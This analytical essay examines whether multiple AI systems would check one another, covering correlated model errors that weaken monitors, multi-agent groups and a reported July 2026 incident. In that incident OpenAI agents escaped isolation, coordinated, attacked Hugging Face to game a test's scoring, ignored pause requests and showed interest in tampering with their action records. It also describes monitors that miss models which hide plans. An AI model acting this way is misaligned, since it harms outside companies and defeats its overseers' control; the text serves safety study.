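Two AI systems can differ in their developers, training, aims and operators, but a difference in one of these doesn't guarantee a difference in the others. A bank and a hospital may use the same open-weight model for different aims, but a message that tricks the bank's copy will probably trick the hospital's too. Models from two rival laboratories were trained on much the same web pages, and one may also have been trained on the other's answers, which is called distillation.

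Copies of one model are the hardest case for the idea that AI systems will check one another. An operator can give each copy a different task, but the task is usually a short set of instructions on top of identical training. If training has left the model with a tendency to seek power, every copy has it, whichever customer it works for. The copies might not need to communicate, because copies that reason in the same way can reach the same decision separately. Thousands of them could therefore act as one machine without anybody changing their instructions.

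AI systems with different aims won't necessarily check one another either. A program that writes advertisements shares no aims with a machine that is taking over power stations, but it won't try to stop the machine unless somebody has given it a reason and the means to do so.

### Shared mistakes

A second check adds little if it fails whenever the first one does. Suppose each AI monitor misses 20% of attacks. In the middle column of the table, the monitors fail independently. In the last column, half of the attacks that each monitor misses, or 10% of all attacks, fool every monitor.

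| Number of monitors | Attacks that all miss, if failures are independent | Attacks that all miss, if some attacks fool every monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

Language models seem closer to the last column. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On the other, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This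 suggests that the best systems may be the least independent.

Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by estimating from other models how tempting each wrong answer was. They then measured how much more often each pair among 38 models failed in the same way than those estimates would predict, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

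They also looked for a kind of difference that makes failures more independent. Each model answered 100 open-ended questions, and a compression program, similar to those that make zip files, measured how much two models' answers had in common. If *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*) are the compressed lengths of two texts, and *C*(*xy*) is the length when the program compresses them together, the distance between them is

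(*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

Two texts that each compress to 100 kilobytes have a distance of 0.5 if they compress to 150 kilobytes together. If they compress to 200, they share no patterns and their distance is 1.

Tieman and Markou removed the effect of how often each character appears, then compared these distances with the models' failures on ten separate tests. Excess agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different, which is 48% lower. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers had almost no such effect. A company that wants independent monitors can therefore do better by choosing models that are far apart on this measure than by simply buying from two developers. But the link was weak for any individual pair, and even the most different models failed together more often than expected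 by chance.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. On a test described in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote couldn't pick it out. (The weaker models in the vote also dragged it down.)

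*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasts. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. If *n* equally accurate forecasters have errors with a correlation of *ρ*, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging those of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of them could be worth more than 1.3. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people are worth about 2.1 independent forecasters, and a large crowd is worth nearly five. The human figures come from earlier work on other questions, so the comparison is rough.

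These studies suggest that many AI systems would overlook the same attack. They are much weaker evidence about whether the systems would side with the attacker. Two models can share a misconception about Colombian law and still work faithfully for opposing clients, as two human lawyers can.

### Groups that act together

Genewein and colleagues treat large groups of AI systems as one of four routes to superintelligence, alongside bigger models, new kinds of AI and self-improvement. Such a group could be an automated company whose members work towards a common goal. It could also be a market where agents follow their own incentives and prices coordinate them, so that the market solves problems no member understands. At the extreme, all the members could be copies of one agent.

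A group of machines could be much more centralised than a human organisation. A human chief executive can't talk to 100,000 employees, so companies need layers of managers, who lose and distort information. An AI chief executive could talk to everyone, which would make it easier for a group to act as a single machine.

Genewein and colleagues write that coordination takes more work as a group grows, that a false claim can spread from member to member, and that a few corrupt members may mislead the rest. Human groups gain both from doing many tasks in parallel and from having members who specialise. Today's AI groups gain mostly from working in parallel, because their specialists are often the same general model with different instructions. It is an open question whether a group of near-identical models can produce more than the sum of its parts.

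The wider obstacles to superintelligence also apply to groups of AI systems. Developers could run short of training data, money, chips or energy, neural networks might not be enough, and governments might slow development after an accident. Nobody knows how to measure general ability quickly and reliably above the human level, so a group that tried to improve itself might not be able to tell which changes had worked. The limits of training on human ideas might matter less to a group than to a single system. If such training keeps each AI from inventing fundamentally new concepts, individual systems might level off near human ability while large groups of them kept improving.

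If specialisation matters, the critics have a stronger case, because copies are easy to unite but may add little to one another, while a group of truly different systems might achieve more but would be harder to turn into one machine. If parallel work is enough, copies have the advantage both in what they can achieve and in how easily they can be united.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that general intelligence might first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. One agent might be good at finding data, another at programming and a third at negotiating, and together they could do things that none could do alone. The paper calls this a "patchwork" AGI. The idea resembles the city of people and agents that Evans and colleagues expect, but the paper focuses on safety. Developers usually test agents one at a time, and every member of a dangerous group might pass. The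 paper therefore proposes governing the group itself, through controlled markets with rules for how agents deal with one another and records that people can audit.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out that if safety certification makes an agent slower and more expensive, customers in such markets may choose its less careful competitors. To prevent this, the rules would have to bind every agent in the market or reward the certified ones enough to cover the cost.

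Competition between owners doesn't ensure that their agents compete. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for two rival firms in a simulated market. The copies could see each other's past prices but couldn't exchange messages, and nobody told them to collude. Prices still settled above the competitive level. Keeping prices high is very different from overpowering anyone, but the experiment shows that systems with different owners can end up cooperating at other people's expense.

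### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, copies of two OpenAI models cooperated on a much larger scale without being asked. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test. It meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet, but some got around both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

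Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. The agents tried to cheat by attacking Hugging Face's systems to find out how OpenAI scored the test. They had misunderstood the scoring, so the attack could not have improved their results.

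The agents quickly organised themselves, dividing up the work, appointing owners for particular jobs and setting rules for when others should wait. One agent directed hundreds of others and, METR estimates, sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances on the test, because the results would help the rest. Agents also understood very short messages from unfamiliar agents almost at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar problems.

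Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. That figure probably overstates how readily an average copy would join, since it leaves out agents that never took part in the discussion. METR also had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scoring system, but only 21 as wanting to help their peers or strengthen the group. Nobody checked these classifications closely. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they had the same problem, and loyalty to other copies played a smaller part.

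The agents also did not act as one. Some declined to join because they judged the attack unethical, and others objected to particular tactics. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, several began to sign their messages cryptographically. In one exchange that OpenAI describes, an agent stopped because it had no authority to harm an outside company, then continued when another agent told it to. A group that accepts orders so easily can grow fast, but an opponent who got into the conversation might be able to misdirect it.

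The incident gives Yudkowsky's side evidence that separating copies and giving them different tasks doesn't keep them independent. The agents developed a common aim during the test without any person instructing them to. About 95% of them were copies of one unreleased research model and the other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so two different models cooperated. Both came from OpenAI, so the incident doesn't show whether a competitor's model would have joined. METR notes that agents from other companies have improvised similar message boards in other incidents, but it doesn't report a group that combined agents from several companies.

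OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began because it had trained its models to work with other agents on shared tasks, and they carried the habit into settings where it was forbidden. If so, different training might produce copies that are much less likely to act together. OpenAI is now training models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. This distrust might be hard to reconcile with the teamwork that customers want.

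The strongest fact for the critics is that an outsider with interests of its own noticed the attack and resisted it. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack only on 20 July. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. A company that owned every computer involved might have taken even longer to realise what was happening.

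But Hugging Face faced a weakened group. A large fraction of the agents, including all the main attack coordinators that METR identified, stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. After losing access to Hugging Face, other agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July. The agents were also trying to pass a test. A machine trying to take over would have had more reason to stay hidden, and might not have attacked a company with many security experts.

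### Defenders and attackers

At Hugging Face, the attackers were faster than the defenders. Their first serious breach came early on 11 July, and they had broad access about a day later. The company needed roughly another day to lock them out. One incident can't show who would win in general, particularly since nobody there expected hundreds of AI agents.

AI can also strengthen defences before an attack. In August 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for automated systems that find and repair software flaws. Together, the seven finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used programs and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Claude Mythos Preview has since helped companies find flaws on a much larger scale. But attackers can still exploit a flaw until someone writes a repair and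 users install it.

An attacker needs to find only one flaw to break into a system. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and its defenders repair 90. If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each of the remaining ten, it will find at least one about 65% of the time. If the defenders repair 99, the chance falls to 10%.

The models' shared mistakes help the defenders. An attacker that uses the same model as the defenders will tend to miss the flaws they missed. If that cut its chance of finding each of the ten flaws from 10% to 1%, it would get in only about 10% of the time. A machine well ahead of everyone else's AI would not miss the same flaws, so the defenders would lose this protection against the strongest attacker. Genewein and colleagues expect cheaper AI to make both attackers and defenders use much more of it, and they name such contests as a case where older models may not be good enough.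 Giving defenders early access to the newest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, therefore helps more than giving them more copies of old ones.

AI monitors might also catch an attack as it develops. OpenAI says the system it now uses to read its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI tested these claims itself, after it knew what to look for, but they are plausible because the agents wrote openly about the attack in their reasoning. They would be less reassuring for a model that had learned to keep its plans out of what it writes. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed an interest in tampering with the record of their actions, although few did so, and only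 in small tests.

An alarm also needs someone to act on it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board. The people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp its significance, and OpenAI resumed the tests. Under its new rules, staff must pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

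The investigation afterwards had to rely on AI as well. METR had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. It gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Once, it described a plainly malicious and deceptive act without clearly identifying it as one. They saw no sign that it was lying but could not rule that out. A model from another developer would have been a more independent check, though OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential records.
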